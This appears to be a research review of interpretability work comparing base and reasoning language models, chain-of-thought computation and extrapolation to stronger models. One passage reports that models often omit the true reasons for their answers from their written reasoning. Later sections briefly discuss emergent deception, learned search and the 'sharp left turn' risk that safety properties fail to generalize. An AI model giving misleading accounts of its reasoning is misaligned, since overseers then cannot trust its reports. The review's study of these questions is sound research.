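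Distillation produced many emergent heads, while about two thirds of the heads in the old circuit and all of its MLPs remained active. Park and colleagues say that the new heads "extend, rather than replace, existing model machinery". Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions also added many heads, most of which stayed in the circuit until the end of training. During reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by contrast, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few remained at the end. But reinforcement learning activated many more heads in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, perhaps because that model started out weaker at mathematics.

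To test whether emergent heads matter, the researchers disabled about 5–10 of them in two distilled models:

| Test | 1.5B, intact | 1.5B, heads disabled | 7B, intact | 7B, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6% | 17.1% | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 66.2% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 78.3% |

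Three of the four scores rose in the 7B model when these heads were disabled, although Park and colleagues report that disabling them consistently lowers performance. Their claim is true only of the smaller model. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a change of 3.3 points is a single problem.

The way the circuits were built also makes it hard to tell whether a head is new. The base model's circuit was built from connections that favour the opening of its own kind of answer, such as "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's from connections that favour openings like "Okay, so I have this problem". The two circuits could differ because the models are producing different text. A head can also enter a circuit because its score rose slightly and crossed the cutoff.

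One experiment suggests that some of the heads that emerged during reinforcement learning were already at work before that training. When the activity of such heads was halved in the original model, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its scores on two other tests rose. The fall amounts to only three problems, but it would be surprising if the heads had done nothing before.

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 80% with reasoning and 30% without. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when the model reasoned, and more heads were active when it did not. A large difference in accuracy therefore does not require a separate set of reasoning heads, though the written text itself may account for some of the difference.

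### The missing evidence for new algorithms

There is evidence that reinforcement learning changes when models use the mechanisms they already have. This evidence covers models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and is most complete for the smallest. The evidence that training adds new components is good for object tracking at 7 billion parameters but mixed for reasoning models, where ablations cover only a few models.

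No study here identifies an algorithm that a reasoning model has and its base model lacks. Distilled models are the most promising place to look for one, because they solve more problems than their base models even when both get many attempts, and steering the base models reproduces little of the improvement. But extending an existing mechanism could also produce both results. In Ward's experiment, distillation built backtracking partly from a representation already in the base model.

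A direct test would follow Prakash's method. Researchers could find the distilled model's circuit for one step, such as detecting an error in an intermediate result, and then check whether the same heads do the same job in the base model given the same text. If the base model had no working version of the circuit and could not use the distilled model's intermediate values, the case for a new algorithm would be much stronger. The test should also include models trained by reinforcement learning for much longer than 450 steps, and models above 32 billion parameters, which none of these comparisons cover.

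## Have reasoning models moved the computation into the text they write?

A reasoning model may have much the same attention heads and neurons as its base model and still solve a problem differently, because it runs them thousands of times before it answers. Computation has moved into the text if a weaker model did it in one forward pass and a stronger model does it in steps that it writes out.

### What has to fit into one pass

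Suppose a model that writes one digit per token has to multiply 47 by 86. It could write the calculation out:

47 × 80 = 3760

47 × 6 = 282

3760 + 282 = 4042

| The model is about to write | Numbers already in the text | What it has to work out internally |
|---|---|---|
| 3760 | 47, 86 | 47 × 80 |
| 282 | 47, 86, 3760 | 47 × 6 |
| 4042, after the steps above | 47, 86, 3760, 282 | The sum, with its carries |
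| 4042, with nothing written | 47, 86 | Both products and the sum, with its carries |

If the model writes no intermediate steps, its first token is the 4 of 4042. The thousands digit of 3760 is 3, and it becomes 4 only because 6 + 8 in the tens column carries into the hundreds, where 7 + 2 + 1 carries again. A model that calculates this way must have 3760, 282 and both carries in its internal values before it writes anything. A rough estimate of the product would also give the first digit, but not the last two.

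The number of layers limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence in one pass. A result from layer 10 can feed layer 11 but not layer 9. A longer prompt adds more vectors in parallel but no more layers. A result in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 1,000 passes, and each can build on the ones before it.

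### What written steps add in theory

Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row and a model has to give their final order. If the model writes down the new order after each move, it has one easy step to do per pass. Without writing these steps, it has to combine all the moves within its layers, and the theory predicts that it will fail on a long enough series of moves, however many layers it has.

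Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Without written steps, its depth limits the number of successive operations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps for an input of length n:

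| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the orders of the cups |
| About n² | Also decide whether one node in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

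The limits in this table depend on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition can be computed in parallel, and one layer was enough for addition modulo 2. Researchers believe the other three tasks (combining rearrangements, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit) must be computed in sequence. The networks needed only a few layers for these when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed.

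A network could still compute 47 × 86 in one pass. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow, and a network could store the answer to any single product. The two partial products also don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them in parallel. Writing out the steps helps with a problem like this because it makes each pass easier.

### Erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a prediction about trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes can reach. If researchers erase a model's finished chain of thought and make it answer immediately, only a fixed number of passes contribute to the answer, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, no matter how it was trained.

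The test used series of rearrangements of five objects, limited to the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. If the usual conjecture holds, a transformer that doesn't write out intermediate results can do no better on long series than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. Four-layer transformers that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved series of up to 128 perfectly. Replacing those written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Networks that reached 71–80% after reinforcement learning also fell to chance without their written results.

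Without a chain of thought, networks could follow only a limited number of moves, even when training supplied the right result at every position. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. They could, however, add 128 numbers modulo 60 perfectly. The order of the numbers doesn't affect that sum, so the network can combine them in parallel.

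The networks stayed at chance when they wrote only every second result or fewer. The theory doesn't require this failure, since a four-layer network can follow about 30 moves in one pass, so it should be able to skip some of the written results. The networks probably failed because training didn't produce a working method, not because they had too few layers.

The theory also limits how far a chain can shrink. He and colleagues proved that

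accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ difference between the model's chains and any that a fixed number of passes could write

The difference ranges from 0, when the two sources produce the same chains with the same probabilities, to 1, when they never produce the same chain. If a model gets 90% right on a task whose ceiling is 30%, the difference is at least 0.6. A fixed number of passes therefore cannot closely reproduce the chains of a model that scores well above the ceiling.

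### The same reasoning models with and without their text

Nobody knows the ceiling for mathematics problems, but researchers can still measure how much accuracy depends on the text. He et al. let four reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then altered the chains and forced an immediate answer. Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Qwen3-32B.

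On MATH500, replacing the chain with filler cost each model between 52 and 60 percentage points. The models still got between 13% and 33% right, with the largest doing best. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points, and it solved none when its chain was empty. When the group kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy on AIME 2024 was:

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Kept part already states the answer |
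|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Half a chain therefore helped little unless it already contained the answer. The model seems to have rarely been close enough to a solution to finish it in one pass, though these averages don't show which problems it solved.

Studies differ in what they mean by "without reasoning." In the comparison by Park and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 30% of AIME 2024 with its reasoning mode off. The larger Qwen3-32B solved none in the test by He and colleagues, which allowed it to write only the answer. A model with its reasoning mode off can still write out a solution before it answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

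A drop after erasure can also overstate how much the model depends on the text. A model that has always reasoned before answering may do badly with filler in place of its reasoning because the input is unfamiliar, just as ablation can do damage by giving a network unfamiliar values. Results from the four ways of erasing the chain differed by at most 11 points, so the choice of filler has some effect but does not explain losses of 52 points or more.

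The group also gave Qwen3 models the problem with 60 possible results, described in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Having too few layers cannot explain why the models failed on four rotations without a chain, since two-layer networks trained for the task could handle eight. The Qwen models also failed without a chain on the version that amounts to addition modulo 60, which a model can in principle do in one pass. A general model may need written steps well before it reaches any theoretical limit, because it has never learned to do the task in one pass.

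### Does the text do the work?

In He and colleagues' tests, shuffling the sentences of a finished reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. By then the model had already done the reasoning and only had to find the sentence that stated the answer, wherever it appeared, so the result doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as emptying the chain, even though the answer remained intact in 33–45% of the shuffled chains.

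These tests show that accuracy falls when the model has to answer at once. If the computation has moved into the text, changing an intermediate result there should also change the answer. To test this in the multiplication example, a researcher could change 282 to 292 and let the model continue. If it then wrote 4052, it would be using the written number. If it still wrote 4042, it might have computed the product internally or noticed the mistake. Cutting or shuffling a finished chain cannot distinguish these cases, because the chain often still contains the answer and the model can copy it.

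A model can also need its text to reach an answer even if the text doesn't honestly explain that answer. He and colleagues cite work by Miles Turpin and colleagues and by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which models often left the true reasons for an answer out of their chains. Their own theorems require only that the model can use what a chain contains, not that the chain is truthful or even readable. A model could carry out a long calculation in its text and leave out the hint that made it choose that calculation. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is a different case, because Claude gave it after producing the sum.

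### Several steps inside one pass

Models still do some reasoning without writing it out. A common test asks a question that requires two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall the year, then use it to find the country, but it could also answer correctly if it had seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together in training and simply associated them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

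Another way to rule out such associations is to train a model on invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did with several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Suppose a model learns that Mira's husband is Tolan and, separately, that Tolan was born in Veska. Asked where Mira's husband was born, it can write "Tolan" and then recall the city. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of the facts was real.

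Success therefore depends on more than the number of steps. This may be because the second fact has to be available in a later layer than the one that retrieves the first. A fact that appears in many places in the pretraining text may be easier to retrieve late in the forward pass, though the result does not establish this.

Researchers at Anthropic examined such intermediate steps directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates a direction in the model's internal values for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the values in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write that token now or later. The lens therefore shows which words the model's internal values make it more likely to write, even if it never writes them.

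When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

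The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some trace of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

The same lens shows intermediate steps in arithmetic. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens showed 21 as the leading candidate about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% later and 49 only at the end. Activation patching confirmed this order. All three numbers had begun to rise together in earlier layers, though, so the steps overlapped.

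A model could hold 3760 and 282 in a similar way while it multiplies 47 by 86, but the experiment does not show that it does. In another of the paper's tests, swaps also worked poorly on number words, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens does not match how the model represents them. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and 3760 takes more than one in many tokenizers.

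Some of the processing in a pass doesn't depend on these representations. Replacing Spanish with French in the lens changed which author a model named for a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that words the model could say play a special role in flexible reasoning, while more routine processing happens without them. If so, writing a step down may require little conversion, because the intermediate result is already in a form close to a word.

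### Tokens with no content

Written text could also help simply by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Researchers separate this effect from that of the text's content by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. Each position still has its own vectors, which can contain information from the question and partial results. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Filler therefore allows more parallel work but not more successive steps.

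Older models did not seem to use the extra computation that filler tokens allow. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites results in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than without it. It also warns that these failures do not show what larger models will do.

*Reading Between the Dots* finds that two later models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do use filler dots for computation when they retrieve facts, combine numbers in parallel and manipulate strings. Attention carries information about the question through the filler to the answer. When researchers replaced the internal values stored at the filler positions in one example with those from another, the answers swapped too. This is strong evidence that these positions hold part of the calculation, even though the visible text contains none of it.

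The two results come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure how much models have improved. They do show that an output can be long without containing a useful chain of thought. If filler helps, the model may be doing more work in parallel within its layers without moving any of it into the text.

### Has the ability to answer at once grown too?

In He and colleagues' tests on MATH500, the largest model solved the most problems without its chain of thought, while the share of problems that depended on it stayed at 52–60 percentage points at every model size. They infer that a larger model can do more in one pass but still needs to write out its reasoning for as many problems. The larger models' gain on this test was mostly in what they could do in one pass. We might not expect that gain if models had only moved their computation into text.

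The evidence about size is weaker than it looks because the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was also trained differently from the three smaller ones, which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Swaps succeeded more often in Claude Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku, but this is also hard to interpret because the success rate depends on how well the lens captures the intermediate step as well as how much the model relies on it. A better comparison would give models from one family the same problems with and without written steps, and would train each model to answer immediately so that the request is familiar.

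Still, a model could get better both within one pass and through written steps. A model that can do more in one pass can take larger steps in its text. It might write 47 × 86 = 4042 as a single line in a long proof, where a weaker model would need three lines. Its chain could then get shorter on easy problems while the hardest problems it can solve still need a long one.

Work can also move back from the text into the layers. Some training methods take models that write out their steps and teach them to answer without writing those steps. He and colleagues point out that such a model still answers in one pass, so the task's ceiling still applies to it. Other methods feed an internal vector back into the model in place of a written token. A fixed number of these cycles has the same limit as a fixed number of passes, but if the number grows with the problem, the cycles can provide the successive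 steps that a written chain would. Serial computation therefore requires feeding results back into the model, but not necessarily as readable text.

### What "relocated" should mean

The network still computes every written step in a forward pass, so only the procedure for the whole problem can move into the text. Suppose an older model multiplies two numbers and produces 4042 in one pass, while a newer one writes the partial products, 3760 and 282, and then their sum, 4042. The newer model combines the products in the text, but it still has to add 3760 and 282 internally, and it may use the same digit circuits or rules that the older model uses for any other sum. In that case, the procedure for multiplication would have changed while the mechanism for addition stayed the same.

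*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) offers some indirect support. The parts of Gemma-2-2b that matter for addition vary with the lengths of the numbers, but Sun reports that chain-of-thought prompting can make a model's circuits more consistent across versions of a task. We would expect this if writing out the work breaks different problems into similar small steps, though similar circuits do not prove that each step uses the same algorithm.

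"Relocated" also implies that the work was once done inside a forward pass. This may be true of the third of MATH500 problems that Qwen3-32B can answer without a chain of thought, if the steps it writes out are the ones it would otherwise take internally. The word fits AIME 2024 poorly, because the same model solved none of those problems without a chain of thought. On those problems, writing lets the model do a longer calculation than it could in one pass, and there may have been no earlier internal version to relocate.

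Researchers could use the rule neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified to test which mechanism Llama 3 8B relies on for a single written step. They could have the model write out multiplications and disable its addition neurons only while it adds the partial products. If it then made the same kinds of mistakes as it does on ordinary sums with those neurons disabled, it would be using its old addition mechanism within the written procedure.

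## How can one argue from these cases to stronger models?

Most of the mechanisms that researchers have worked out in detail belong to networks that are small or several years old. What they imply about stronger models, including ones nobody has built yet, is a matter of argument. One argument concludes that stronger models will replace the mechanisms of weaker ones:

1. Small networks memorize answers, then discard them for a general rule.
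2. Language models now rely on heuristics for tasks such as arithmetic.
3. Heuristics limit how accurate a model can become.
4. Further gains will therefore come from other mechanisms, which will replace the heuristics.

### Testing the argument for replacement

The first premise describes Nanda's network well, but Song and Ye found that small networks can learn a rule without a memorizing stage, and Singh's networks lost a general strategy as training went on. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports sudden improvements in models that saw their training data only once. These models at first did badly on both training and test examples, so they had no successful table to discard. They gradually formed useful internal features and then suddenly mastered the task. Language models also see most of their text about once, so these models may be the closer comparison.

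A table is also a poor model for a bag of heuristics. It needs a new entry for every example, whereas a heuristic for results that end in 8 covers a tenth of all sums, including new ones. Even if rules always replaced tables, it would not follow that algorithms replace heuristics.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. Llama 3 8B uses many small rules for arithmetic, though researchers disagree about what those rules take as input. For the sentences with two names, the Pythia models use a recognizable three-step algorithm.

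The third premise combines two limits. A bag of heuristics can fail because its rules support the right answer too weakly, or because no rule separates the right answer from a wrong one. Better weighting can fix weak support. Suppose the right answer's lead over the best-supported wrong answer is normally distributed across problems, with a standard deviation of 1. If the average lead is 1, the model gets 16% of problems wrong. Raising the average lead to 2 cuts this to 2.3%, and raising it to 3 cuts it to 0.13%, with no new rules. Llama's errors on short sums seem to come from weak support, since its rule neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong. Small rules can also reach near-perfect accuracy, as they do in OthelloGPT's choice of legal moves.

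Better weighting doesn't help when rules are missing. Suppose a model identifies a sum by its last digit and by the block of ten it falls in, such as 150–159. Sums below 1,000 require 100 blocks, and sums below a billion require 100 million. A procedure that works column by column needs only a few more parts for each extra digit. This particular set of rules therefore limits how well the model can add long numbers.

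But a model can get past the ceiling without abandoning its rules. If it writes out a long calculation, each step may be a short sum that the old rules already cover. It could also split the blocks into separate rules for tens, hundreds and so on, which would turn the bag of heuristics into something close to a column-by-column algorithm.

The conclusion also follows only if training will find the better mechanism and then remove the old one, and the premises establish neither. Ye's transformers had enough layers to solve the two-chain graphs, but their training data favoured a heuristic. Goat became better at tracking objects by adding heads to its existing circuit.

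### The case for extension: learning more skills

The best-developed account on which progress mostly adds to what a model can do comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size while some abilities appear suddenly. The smooth fall follows a power law, in which every doubling of the model's size cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Their explanation has three parts:

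- Predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in order of usefulness. Larger models get further down the list.
- The frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law.

If the kth quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and all quanta help equally when they apply, then after n quanta

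loss − lowest possible loss ∝ 1/n^α

If α = 1, a model with only the first quantum lacks the one it needs on 39% of examples. With ten quanta this falls to 5.8%, and with 100 to 0.6%. Each new quantum suddenly improves performance on the examples that need it, but there are so many quanta, and the later ones affect the average so little, that the overall curve looks smooth. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size. In the Pythia models the measured exponent was only 0.083, so doubling the size reduced the loss by about 6%.

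To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues made a dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd, and some puzzles are much more common than others. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while their average loss followed a power law. But the researchers built the data to fit the hypothesis, so the result is weak evidence about language.

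The evidence from language models was mixed. On most tokens, Pythia's loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most predictions draw on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, placing tokens together if training on them would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The groups' sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. In a talk on the paper, Michaud (2023) said it was complicated whether the account describes language modelling.

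Larger experiments have since strengthened part of it. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed level, dropped over a short interval and levelled off again. The group used the times of these drops, and one shared shape for all of them, to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell with more training, more data or a larger model. When they gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, validation loss fell 11% faster.

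This is good evidence that smooth averages hide many local improvements. It is weaker evidence that each improvement is an indivisible skill, because Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to every token, and a curve with an adjustable width can also fit fairly gradual progress. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

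### Can a new skill make an old one useless?

The quantization model assumes that a stronger network has all the quanta of a weaker one and some more, so no skill is ever replaced. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn. Neither loss curves nor accuracy curves can show which is true.

In the quantization model, a column-by-column procedure for addition could be a later quantum that makes an earlier one redundant. But the benefit of each quantum would then depend on which others the network has, so the simple formula above would no longer hold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects more generally that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent contributions and leaves out how they build on each other.

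Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add these dependencies. In their version,

time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty given the skills already learned / how often the data requires it

Suppose that a component takes 6 units of work to learn, and that a skill which uses it takes 12 units from scratch but 4 once the component is in place. If the data requires the skill 1.1 times as often as the component, learning the component takes 6 units of time and learning the skill from scratch takes 10.9, so the network learns the component first and builds on it. If the data requires the skill five times as often, learning it from scratch takes 2.4 units of time, so the network first learns a shortcut that doesn't use the component.

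Minniti and colleagues found this reversal in networks trained on nested puzzles. At a ratio of 1.1, the networks learned the components first, and at 5 they learned most of the composite skills first. Whether a network extends what it has therefore depends on the mix of training data as well as size. However, their version also doesn't allow a network to lose a skill, and they have not tested it on natural language.

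A change of architecture complicates the argument further, because a new design may be able to represent skills that an older one could not. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model to study how this affects scaling.

### What writers on AI have predicted

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. In the best case, they write in a passage that Trott quotes, researchers could catalogue features once, as in a periodic table, and recognize them in every model. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah's group also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and others don't. Later results look most like this one. Tigges and colleagues found the same algorithm in models of many sizes,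 although the attention heads carrying it out changed, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks shared principles but not identical circuits.

Jacob Steinhardt emphasized change more. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) argues that steady quantitative growth produces new kinds of behaviour that we would miss by extrapolating from current systems. This is compatible with both replacement and extension, since adding one skill can be enough to produce new behaviour. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) makes a claim closer to this report's question, that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. One of its examples is a model that reasons in writing instead of answering directly. Under this report's definitions, that is relocation at most, because the direct method has not gone away. Qwen3-32B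 can still answer a third of MATH500 problems without reasoning in writing first.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is more specific about when training would produce search, meaning a process that compares possible options against a goal, instead of a set of heuristics. Varied tasks favour search because training can't prepare a heuristic for every situation. A preference for compact models also favours it, since one search procedure can handle cases that would otherwise need many rules. Pressure to answer quickly favours heuristics because searching takes computation. The look-ahead in the chess network Leela suggests that training can produce something like search within a single forward pass, but it doesn't suggest that this search displaced simpler rules.

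In a 2022 essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will generalize far beyond its training while the properties that made it safe will not. He compares this to human evolution. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the comparison fails because human abilities grew rapidly when culture let people pass on what they had learned during their lives, and AI training has no similar untapped source of progress.

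Soares's prediction could come true even if stronger models keep their old mechanisms. A new mechanism might bypass whatever made a model safe, but an old one could also fail because the model now acts in situations where that mechanism never worked. Finding a safety-relevant circuit intact in a stronger model would address only the first danger.

### Which findings should carry over?

These predictions all go from observed systems to unobserved ones. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of inference in biology and economics. James Woodward analyses causes in terms of interventions. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, one thing directly causes another if changing the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Woodward adds that these relationships can hold under some changes and break under others. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how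 far we stretch it, until we stretch it too far. The relationship is causal up to that point, and he calls it invariant under the changes for which it holds.

A circuit can be a real cause of a model's answers in the same limited way. We can ask which changes a mechanism survives instead of whether it "generalizes". The algorithm for sentences with two names survived a large increase in the size of Pythia models. The number of heads a model needs is less stable, since it differed sharply between Pythia and Qwen2.5.

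Some changes also alter the system a finding describes. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. Landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers. This undermined the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to secure labour. An accurate account of the old village economy would have been a poor guide to the new one. Heavy further training could likewise change the conditions under which a circuit worked.

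Steel also describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. We extrapolate because we can't study the target fully, but to know that the target resembles the case we did study, we seem to need the knowledge we lack. His solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the two only at the stages where a difference would matter most. For example, aflatoxins, a group of toxic compounds, cause cancer in rats but did not in studies of mice, and it would be unethical to test them on people. Researchers found that a late stage of metabolism detoxifies the poison very effectively in mice, but not in rats or humans. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could learn this without tracing the whole process in humans.

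The method works only if a difference earlier in the process shows up at the stage we compare. In language models, final answers often don't show such differences, because separate rules and an imprecise carrying procedure can produce similar mistakes. Comparing how two models represent the carry would be more informative.

Researchers also can't make this kind of comparison for a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas humans were at least available for some tests. But they can build up a record by predicting newer models' mechanisms from older ones, examining the newer models, and counting how often the predictions were right. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (Guala, 2010) suggests that some extrapolation may not need process tracing, and extrapolating from a good enough record might be an example.

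We also have better grounds for extrapolating from a base model to its further-trained version than from a small model to a large one trained from scratch. A reasoning model usually inherits working circuits from its base model, much as species often share a mechanism because they inherited it from a common ancestor. A large model trained from scratch can resemble a smaller one only through similar data, design and training.

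The question of how much two models should resemble each other when neither inherits its mechanisms from the other is similar to an old debate about multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different bodies could all feel pain, and Jerry Fodor concluded that psychology can have its own laws even if no single physical description fits every case they cover. If networks are like this, two models with the same ability may have little in common inside. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think genuine cases are rarer than philosophers have assumed, because many differences don't affect how a thing does its job. For example, changing a corkscrew's color doesn't change how it pulls a cork, but adding a lever does.

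By this standard, moving an attention head to another layer is a superficial change, like changing a corkscrew's colour. If Zhong and colleagues are right about their networks, adding by midpoints instead of angles is a genuine difference in method. But finding two methods for a task doesn't mean there are many, and the task may rule out most alternatives.

### When to expect replacement

The experiments and theories together suggest several conditions that make one outcome likelier than the other:

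| | Replacement is likelier if | Extension is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of covering more cases | The old mechanism needs new parts for each case | Its existing parts cover new cases |
| Limit on accuracy | It cannot separate some right answers from wrong ones | Its signals are only weak or imprecise |
| Pressure from training | Keeping it raises the loss or the penalty on weights | Keeping it costs little |
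| Usefulness of its parts | The better method has no use for them | The better method builds on them |
| Starting point | Training starts from random weights | Training starts from a working model |

The first two conditions favor the development of a new mechanism during training, but they do not remove the old one. If training does not penalize keeping the old mechanism, we should expect it to remain but have less influence than the new one. In Varma's theory, even a penalty on large weights can leave a less efficient circuit in place.

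A limit on accuracy also matters only if it affects the training loss. The table in Nanda's network failed on unseen pairs, but training never included those pairs, so the failure didn't raise the loss. The network dropped the table because weight decay penalized the large weights it needed. A language model keeps training on new text, so a mechanism that fails on new cases does raise its training loss. For language models, the limit on accuracy may therefore matter more than in the grokking experiments, and the size of the weights needed to store answers may matter less.

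The conditions also give different predictions for different tasks. No rule leads from a country's name to its capital's name, so even a more capable model has to store each capital it knows. Long addition is a better candidate for replacement, because block-by-block rules come to take up a lot of the model's capacity and leave errors that show up in the training loss. But a column-by-column procedure could still use the rules for single digits, so we should expect a stronger model to keep those and drop at most the rules for large blocks.
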